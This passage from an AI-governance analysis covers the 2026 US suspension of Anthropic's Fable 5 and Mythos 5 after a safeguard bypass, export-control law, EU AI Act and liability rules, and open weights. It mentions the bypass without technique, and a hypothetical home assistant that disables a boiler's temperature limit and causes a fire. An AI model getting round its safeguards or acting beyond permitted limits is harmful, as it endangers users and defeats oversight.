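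At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even those inside the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone from both. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser quoted in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, thinks the administration wanted that result all along.

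The two sides also disagreed about what Amazon had found. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask.

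This evidence favours Anthropic, though Anthropic produced it and chose the reviewer. The government says it had its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong.

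A dispute over access to Mythos may also have contributed. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had cleared a list of 111 organisations for Mythos with the government and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners and had fewer safeguards to get round.

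None of these accounts involves a newly discovered ability. Anthropic had been saying publicly for two months how good its Mythos models were at exploiting software. The government doubted that the safeguards would contain this ability, or that the right people had access to it.

### How access came back

Talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Lutnick lifted both controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

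In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for present and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

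Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the episode still affected users after the order ended.

### An untested legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department can send these letters without first consulting the public, and it had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions behind the order. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied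 to foreigners from every country.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive answers and never see its weights. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

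Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because the same rules exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export provision, even though a determined engineer can recover their source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic. He calls the legal framework plausible and suggests that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon, although the letter restricted the models and not particular answers.

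No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it.

### What the shutdown cost and what it bought

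More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Some defenders lost more than others. A company with its own engineers could have used the models to find and repair flaws during the weeks of the suspension. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already had a long backlog of reported flaws, so a pause in new reports probably delayed few of their repairs. Defenders could also still use Anthropic's other models.

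Foreign defenders had another reason to worry, because the EU lost access within days of Anthropic offering it in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Swire points out that an attacker can enter American networks through a weaker partner abroad, so a restriction meant to protect the United States can also make it more vulnerable. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

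Leaving the models on would also have been risky. Officials had learned of the bypass only the day before and could not be sure how much it unlocked. If it had unlocked the model's full skill at writing exploits, anyone with a subscription could have used a tool that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. The shutdown removed that risk for 18 days and gave the government leverage to obtain Anthropic's promises. But nobody has publicly shown that the bypass exposed that skill, and Anthropic could have built the new classifier while the model was still running.

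### What a power to withdraw models needs

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The June episode suggests what that process would need to include.

Officials need evidence of what a bypass adds to the tools people already have. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that measures how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. Because these companies sell the models, they should not be the only judges. A government laboratory could run the same comparison on several models within days. There will be less evidence about a newly discovered ability. An emergency order based on limited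 evidence is easier to defend if it expires within days unless officials produce stronger evidence.

The response should also be in proportion. Suppose that a weakness causes expected harm H each day, that legitimate use is worth V each day, and that a filter would remove a share h of the harm and a share v of the value. The daily losses are:

- doing nothing: H
- adding the filter: (1 − h)H + vV
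- shutting down: V

The filter beats a shutdown when:

H ÷ V < (1 − v) ÷ (1 − h)

Without a filter, a shutdown is justified as soon as the expected harm exceeds the value. If a filter removes 99% of the harm and 5% of the value, a shutdown is better than the filter only when the expected harm is more than 95 times the value. A shutdown that is reasonable on the first day can therefore become unreasonable once a filter is ready. Doing nothing is better than the filter only when the expected harm is below about a twentieth of the value. These figures are illustrative, and blocking one technique 99% of the time is not the same as removing 99% of the harm.

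Long notice is sometimes impossible because attackers may already be using the weakness, but the developer still needs to know what the weakness is. Anthropic says the June letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence, which is a poor basis for a repair.

A company also needs somewhere to appeal an order. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through the multi-department review that licence applications receive. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) adds that the letter ending the controls contains no criteria for reimposing them and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm is not neutral, but the omissions matter to every customer. An independent reviewer could rule within days, and could still rule after the government had lifted the order.

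People who depend on a model need a backup if it is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and critical customers agree in advance to fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest keeping approved customers connected while others lose access. The government did roughly this on 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown. Spencer Fane advises customers to write contracts that cover withdrawal by government order, including help with moving to another model. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that a contractual promise of uninterrupted service could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon.

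Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow a model down or shut it off, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Having both options would give officials some room to match the order to the danger. But the bill covers only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so it would miss a cheaper model that a new scaffold had made dangerous. Frazier (2026) objected in October, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that lawmakers had left it unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The sponsor, Ted Lieu, still wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast,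 2026).

### Weights that nobody can recall

These powers work only while somebody controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their scheme because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. People who already have the weights can keep using them, and can train the model further to remove its refusals.

The June order shows the difference. The US government could get Fable 5 switched off in an evening. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could also reproduce everything in Amazon's report, but no order could have recalled it because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes its models' weights. Reddie notes that published weights have so far not been subject to export limits for this reason. American officials have since discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, according to a news report republished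 by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Restrictions might keep American companies from offering these models, but criminals could still use them.

People who favour openness argue that it lets more people discover what a model can do. Researchers can examine its internal workings, and a hospital can adapt it using records that it isn't allowed to send to an outside company. They may find useful abilities, as well as flaws that the developer missed. This advantage is smaller than it first seems, because millions of people also explore popular hosted models. Openness helps most when discovery requires altering the model or using private data.

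The June order strengthened a different argument, for independence from any one supplier. Anyone running a downloaded model on their own computers on 12 June kept it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, warned that a nation relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that people outside the United States can build on American models that they may lose at any time, or on domestic and open models, largely Chinese, that are a step behind and carry risks of their own. Alan Woodward, a security professor quoted by Scientific American, fears that China would then control how others use AI. That danger is greater with a hosted Chinese service than with downloaded weights. Moonshot cannot switch off weights that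 users have downloaded, but those users would still depend on it for the next version.

Criminals can also keep using released weights permanently, which is the main reason to test open models harder before release. Because developers can't undo a mistake, they have to accept a lower probability of harm and test the model with the kinds of changes others might make. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that even this copy stayed below the level it classes as "High" risk. This is much better evidence than a test of the original model's refusals, which anyone can remove. But it only shows what OpenAI could do with the methods of 2025. AISI later found that models attack networks more successfully with larger computing budgets, which is a reason to leave a wide margin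 below that level.

How strict the tests should be also depends on what people can already download. Another open model at Kimi's level gives attackers little they don't already have, so withholding it would mostly deprive legitimate users. The first open model to write exploits as well as Mythos Preview would help attackers much more. Its developer could offer it as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights, and look for unexpected abilities while it could still switch the model off. People who need their own copy would have to wait, and the developer would still miss some dangerous uses, but it would discover others in time to withhold the weights.

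## Legal rules and liability for what nobody foresaw

Legislators cannot name an ability that does not exist yet, but they can write broader rules. The EU's AI Act regulates what people use AI systems for and places general duties on the providers of the most capable models. The US government has instead asked developers to show it their models before release. After harm occurs, liability law makes someone pay for what other rules failed to prevent.

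### Rules tied to a system's purpose

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few practices and lists a larger number of "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions and advertising. Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses outside the intended purpose that could result from ordinary human behaviour.

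These rules can cover a new ability when someone uses it for a listed purpose. If a general language model turns out to be good at ranking job applicants, a company that sells it for that purpose legally becomes its provider and has to meet the high-risk rules, even if the developer never thought of recruitment. The developer must tell the seller about known limitations and failures, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

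The rules work less well when users find a purpose that nobody advertised. For example, many people confide in chatbots about their mental health. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for a particular condition would probably count as a medical device, which has its own strict rules. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that most other self-help chatbots fit none of the listed high-risk uses. The Commission decided to collect more evidence before changing the list.

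The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Duties on the most capable models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models differently because they have no single purpose to regulate. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" has extra duties, whatever people use the model for. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties aren't limited to particular abilities, so they can apply to one that users discover after release.

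The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the EU AI Act's test for systemic risk. A model is presumed to meet it if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equally capable or influential, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Training computation is easy to measure in advance, but it does not count improvements made after training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold. Users then connect it to tools with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, as Davidson and colleagues define it. On tasks where the tools help, the model performs like one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold, but the presumption still does not apply.

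Designation can fill this gap. The Commission may consider how many people use a model, how well it scales and what tools it can access, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). But somebody has to notice the new ability first and persuade the Commission that it matters.

### How long it takes to update the rules

The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers legislators have given it. For example, it can raise or lower the computing threshold and add uses to the high-risk list. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this period to six. If drafting and consultation take six to twelve months, the whole process takes nine to eighteen.

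AI can change a lot in that time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourfold in nine months and fourteenfold in eighteen.

The Commission may use a delegated act to add a high-risk use only within the eight existing areas, and only if that use poses at least as much risk as one already on the list. Adding an area or a banned practice requires new legislation.

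| Change | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Designating one model as a systemic risk | Commission | Weeks to months |
| Changing the computing threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | 9 to 18 months |
| Adding a high-risk use in an existing area | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | 9 to 18 months |
| Banning a practice or adding a high-risk area | Parliament and governments, on a Commission proposal | 1 to 5 years |

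The times are estimates. The lower figure for legislation comes from the ban on nudification apps. The upper figure comes from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and most of which began to apply in August 2026.

Regular reviews are supposed to show when a change is needed. The Commission must check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets deadlines of August 2028 for considering new high-risk areas and August 2029 for reviewing the whole Act.

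The Commission was slow to complete its first yearly check. It consulted governments and the public in mid-2025 and examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. It published its findings on 20 May 2026, when the newest of those incidents was almost a year old. Most governments had seen no need for new bans, largely because they had little experience with the existing ones.

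One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malicious software that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger and promised to keep monitoring it. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview by the time the Commission published this reply, but the ban would probably not have applied to Mythos, since Anthropic intended the model for general work and for defence.

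### From the first undressing app to a ban

The ban on nudification apps, which use AI to undress people in pictures, shows how long new legislation can take even when the harm is obvious. A European Commission review found that the AI Act's existing bans did not cover these apps. Those bans deal with AI that manipulates or exploits people into harmful behaviour, but the victim of a fake nude may never have used the system.

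The wider public paid attention after the Grok images appeared around New Year 2026. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban on "nudifier" apps to the outrage over those images. By then the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. Members of the European Parliament added the ban to that bill, as the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes.

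| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | DeepNude appears |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act without a ban on such apps |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| New Year 2026 | Users of X make sexualised images with Grok |
| March 2026 | Parliament proposes the ban as an amendment |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and governments agree on the ban |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission's yearly review reports the gap in the law |
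| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the amended law |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

The ban came seven and a half years after DeepNude, but only eleven months after the Grok images. The second interval was unusually short because a suitable bill was already in progress. Without one, the Commission would have had to write a new proposal. The yearly review contributed little because it reported the gap thirteen days after negotiators had agreed to close it.

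The wording of the ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is a useful model for rules about abilities. The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and sexual material involving children. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a system that, without major technical changes, foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless the company has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

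The second rule can apply to an ability that the developer never wanted. Suppose users find a new way to get intimate images from an ordinary photo editor. The developer might not have been able to foresee the first few, but after people report them, it can hardly call the next ones unforeseeable and has to improve its safeguards. How much correction is reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system, so the law requires less for a model that people have already downloaded.

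The law allows companies to develop the technical ability to make nude images, and it allows medical uses and intimate images made with consent. Because a model cannot determine consent from a photograph, a company that sells a system for making intimate images is expected under the law to provide a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

This approach works because legislators could describe the harmful result exactly and banning it removes little of value. Neither is true of finding software flaws, where the same output may help a criminal or the person repairing the program.

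### Showing models to the US government first

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after delaying an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a framework through which developers can volunteer an unreleased model for assessment. Developers who take part give the government access to the model up to 30 days before release.

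By its own terms, the order cannot be used to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

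The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore do not know what score a model needs on the test, what happens if it scores badly, or how a developer can challenge the result.

Critics on both the left and the right call this licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the export order was an implicit threat to every other developer. It worries that a president could approve one company's models and block a rival's, or give a political party early access, without anyone finding out. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion about licensing. Its writer had predicted it when Trump signed the order.

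In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, a White House spokesman described the policy differently, saying the administration was collaborating with the industry to balance innovation with national security. Just Security notes that companies often agree to voluntary rules out of self-interest, so one should ask what a company gains by joining as well as what it gives up.

A licence in the ordinary sense makes it illegal to release something without permission. No American law does this for frontier models in general, so the critics' claim is about how the government behaves. The claim seems right for June and early July, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models and OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. It is harder to tell whether it is still right, because outsiders cannot see whether later models needed approval too.

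The American approach is much faster than the European one. Commerce acted within about a day after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, while the EU took eleven months to ban nudification apps after the Grok images. But the classified test covers only cyber abilities, so a model with an unexpected and dangerous skill in biology could pass it. The government's testers will also miss some cyber abilities, for the same reasons the developer's own testers do.

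The order is also easy to undo. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day in office, and a later president could do the same to this one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government test of when a model becomes dangerous would be a sound basis for a mandatory system. If Congress created such a system, it could publish the conditions and let developers appeal to a court, which would answer many of the critics' complaints.

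### What a careful developer should have foreseen

Somebody who suffers harm can sue the developer for negligence, which means carelessness that harms another person. The claimant usually has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that the harm was of a foreseeable kind. Both are harder to prove when the harm came from an ability that nobody foresaw.

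The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test of care as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a safety test costs $300,000 and would prevent a harm of $100 million. If a reasonable developer would have put the probability of that harm at 1%, the expected loss (P × L) is $1 million, which is more than the test costs, so skipping it is careless. At 0.1%, the expected loss is only $100,000, so skipping the test is acceptable.

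P is the probability of harm that a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand. A company therefore can't escape liability by saying it never thought about the danger if other developers would have. But if the whole industry would have missed it, P is close to zero and the victim will probably lose.

Two cases about a ship called the *Wagon Mound* show how heavily liability depends on the evidence. In 1951 its crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding, caught fire and caused great damage. When the wharf's owners sued, the trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Australia, held that the operator did not have to pay for the fire.

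The owners of two damaged ships also sued, with different evidence suggesting that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. In 1966 the same court held the operator liable, because the spill would have been easy to prevent and there was no justification for releasing oil into the harbour. So a defendant can be liable for even a remote danger when preventing it would have taken very little effort or expense.

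Victims of AI would have a better chance of winning in court if judges described the harm broadly when deciding whether it was foreseeable. Few developers could have predicted the exact scaffold that the Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025, but all of them knew that criminals might use models to break into computers. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Britain's highest court held that a boy's burns were foreseeable after he knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole, although nobody could have expected the resulting explosion. A developer might reply that the criminal caused the harm. Whether that defence succeeds often depends on how foreseeable the crime was.

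Negligence law can also discourage developers from writing down what they suspect. A company that studies a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence for a future claimant. A company that never studies the danger can still lose in court, because a reasonable developer would have studied it, but the claimant has more to prove.

### Liability without carelessness in the EU

The EU has a separate rule for products, under which the victim does not need to prove carelessness. A manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of damage if a defect in its product caused them. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) updates this rule and makes explicit that software is a product, whether people install it or use it through the internet. It treats AI developers as manufacturers.

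The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model already on sale by then will stay under the 1985 directive, which never mentioned software, until its developer modifies it substantially. A modification is substantial if, for example, it changes what the product does in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment and makes the product more dangerous. Discovering a hidden ability in an old model does not modify the model, so the new rules still would not apply.

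Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, other products people are likely to combine it with, and any capacity to "learn or acquire new features" after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

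This fits a system that keeps learning from its users. It fits less well when a user discovers a skill that a model has had all along, because the model has learned nothing new. The claimant could still argue that the public expects a product to behave safely when people use it in foreseeable ways or connect it to foreseeable tools.

The directive does not cover many of the harms that AI causes. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including psychological harm that a doctor has certified), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. A company whose customer records were stolen gets nothing under these rules, and neither does a person whose only loss is money or privacy, though both may have claims under other laws.

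Open-source software is exempt when its maker supplies it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software as well as in the rest of the product. The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Courts may therefore have to decide whether dangerously wrong advice from a chatbot is a software defect or bad information.

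### The defence that nobody could have known

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This brings foreseeability back into the law, but in a form much harder on the manufacturer than negligence is. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot escape liability by showing that its own staff, or even most of its competitors, did not know about the defect.

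If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the relevant period may extend beyond the day of release. The directive refers to knowledge available when the product went on sale "or during the period in which" the manufacturer controlled it, and a manufacturer that can still send updates remains in control. The word "or" is ambiguous, and the preamble doesn't make its meaning clear. One passage repeats both alternatives, while another mentions only the period of control. If only the period of control counts, a developer could not rely on ignorance at release if somebody discovered the defect while it could still have been fixed.

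The defence should therefore be weak when testers missed an ability. If one ordinary prompt in a million brings it out, a developer could have found it with existing methods by testing enough prompts. The defence is stronger when the harm depends on a technique that nobody had invented.

Countries may remove the defence. They can keep existing exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg made manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects in every product, and Spain did so for food and medicines. A country that wants a new exception must limit it to particular kinds of product and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion.

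### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a company starts selling an AI home assistant in March 2027. It controls heating, locks and appliances, and runs on a language model from another developer. In October a customer, Ana, asks it to warm her house as fast as possible. The assistant opens the boiler's maintenance menu, switches off a temperature limit and causes a fire. The company had not intended the assistant to be able to change this setting, and its tests had missed the ability.

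| Ana's loss | Amount | Covered by the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care and lost wages | €30,000 | Yes |
| Damage to the house | €150,000 | Yes |
| Recovering family photographs from a damaged disk | €2,000 | Yes |
| Equipment used only for work | €8,000 | No |

Ana can claim €182,000 of her €190,000. She may also get compensation for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it. She can sue the company that sold the assistant, and also the model's developer if she can show that the model itself was defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative.

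She has to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the fire. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. If the evidence is too technical for her to prove her case in the usual way, she only needs to show that a defect was likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

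The company might reply that the assistant was safe in March and became dangerous later. That defence would not help if a software update caused the change, because the company controlled the updates. If Ana had ignored a safety update, the company could also blame her, and the court might reduce her compensation.

The outcome may then depend on what others knew. If a user had posted about the maintenance menu in June, the company could have sent an update before October. The development risk defence would then fail if the court counted knowledge gained after the product went on sale. If researchers had already published a method for finding such behaviour before March, the defence would probably fail whether or not the court counted later knowledge. If nobody had a method that could have revealed the defect, the defence would succeed in most countries and Ana would get nothing under the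 directive. In a country that had removed the defence for such products, she would still get her €182,000.

Ana would have a harder time in a negligence case. She would have to show that a reasonable company would have tested whether its assistant could get into a boiler's maintenance menu, and she could usually rely on fewer presumptions. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when they involved AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

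### The case for making developers pay regardless

Strict liability means paying for harm even after taking all reasonable care. The product directive comes close to this, apart from the development risk defence. Supporters of strict liability want to go further for the most capable AI models, because developers know more about them than anybody else and, unlike Ana, can spread the cost of an accident over millions of customers.

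The economist Steven Shavell gave another reason for strict liability in 1980. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has no reason to consider that harm when deciding how much to sell. Strict liability gives it a reason to consider the harm when deciding both how much care to take and how much to sell. The argument applies especially to unforeseen abilities, because the harm they cause is the kind that negligence leaves victims to bear.

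Insurers could discourage risky releases by charging more for them, but they have no past losses from which to price an undiscovered ability. The damage from a large enough disaster could also exceed the developer's insurance and wealth. A company with $50 billion could pay only a twentieth of $1 trillion in damage, so the threat of paying the rest would not affect its decisions. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts address this by adding punitive damages in smaller cases where a much larger disaster could easily have happened.

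### The case against

The main objection is that developers would have to pay for unforeseen harm but would keep little of the unforeseen benefit. When a doctor discovers that a chatbot is good at explaining diagnoses, patients gain, and the developer gets perhaps a few more subscriptions. Suppose a release brings expected benefits B and expected harm H to society. The developer keeps a share s of the benefits and pays for a share λ of the harm. It releases the model when:

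H ÷ B < s ÷ λ

Society gains from the release whenever H is less than B. Take a developer that keeps 20% of the benefits:

| Share of harm the developer pays for | It releases the model if harm is below | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% of the benefit | Withholds many good models |
| 20% | 100% of the benefit | Makes the right choice |
| 5% | 400% of the benefit | Releases many bad models |

A developer makes the right choice about whether to release a system when it pays for the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. But if that share is only 20%, the developer will spend too little on preventing harm, because it will spend at most 20 cents to prevent a dollar of damage. No single share of liability can correct both decisions unless the developer also receives more of the benefit, for example through prizes or subsidies.

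Developers may keep a very small share of the benefits their models create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, a developer facing full liability would withhold any model whose expected harm was more than 2% of its benefit. Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, so it may be wrong for AI companies. Developers can also charge customers for benefits they foresaw and advertised, so they keep a larger share of those than of benefits that users discover later.

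### What happened to medical implants

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sudden increase in liability risk. In the 1980s the American company Vitek sold jaw implants that contained a little Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending itself cost far more than it had earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

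Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits, and found that implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. They found no significant fall in patents for the plastics themselves, so the lawsuits reduced invention by the suppliers' customers rather than by the suppliers.

A company that sells access to a general AI model is in much the same position as DuPont. A small firm might pay a few thousand dollars a year for access and use the model to build a tool for diagnosing a rare disease. If one lawsuit over the tool could cost millions, the AI company may refuse to serve medical firms at all. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the company that built the final product. The directive lets small software suppliers agree with their customers that the customers will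 not seek to recover damages from them, but a large AI company cannot use this protection.

The study measured patents but not patients' health. The fall in patents may have been partly good, because some of the lost inventions might have been as harmful as Vitek's. In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that patents for medical devices fell after American states limited the damages that patients could win from doctors. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make treatment safer. Strong liability could similarly create demand for better AI safeguards.

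A study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) helps reconcile these results. Across American manufacturing, higher liability costs were associated with more research and development up to a point, but with less once the costs became very high. For AI, this favours holding developers liable for the harms they are best placed to prevent, while protecting suppliers from claims far larger than what they could earn from a particular use.

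A common fund could instead pay victims of a harm that nobody could have discovered. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded with a scheme that pays people injured by vaccines, whether or not anybody was at fault. It is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease covered. The EU directive allows countries to set up similar schemes for victims who cannot hold anyone liable.

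A tax on AI companies could pay for such a fund without bankrupting any one of them, though a flat tax would give them no reason to be careful. The vaccine scheme also relies on an official list of injuries. People whose injury is on the list don't normally have to prove that the vaccine caused it, but everybody else does. If an AI fund used a similar list, the first victims of an unforeseen ability would have to prove that the AI caused their injuries, because those injuries would not be listed yet.

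## Preparing society for abilities that cannot be named in advance

Release decisions, monitoring and liability act on AI systems or the companies behind them. Society can also reduce the damage from a harmful ability, even when nobody controls the model. For example, a backup generator can keep a hospital's ventilators running whether a storm, an engineer's mistake or an AI agent has cut the power, so the hospital's managers don't have to predict the cause.

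*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability, taking as given that the ability exists and how far it has spread. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that still occurs.

Bernardi and colleagues expect restricting AI models to become less practical as more people can afford to build them. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

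### Avoid, defend, remedy

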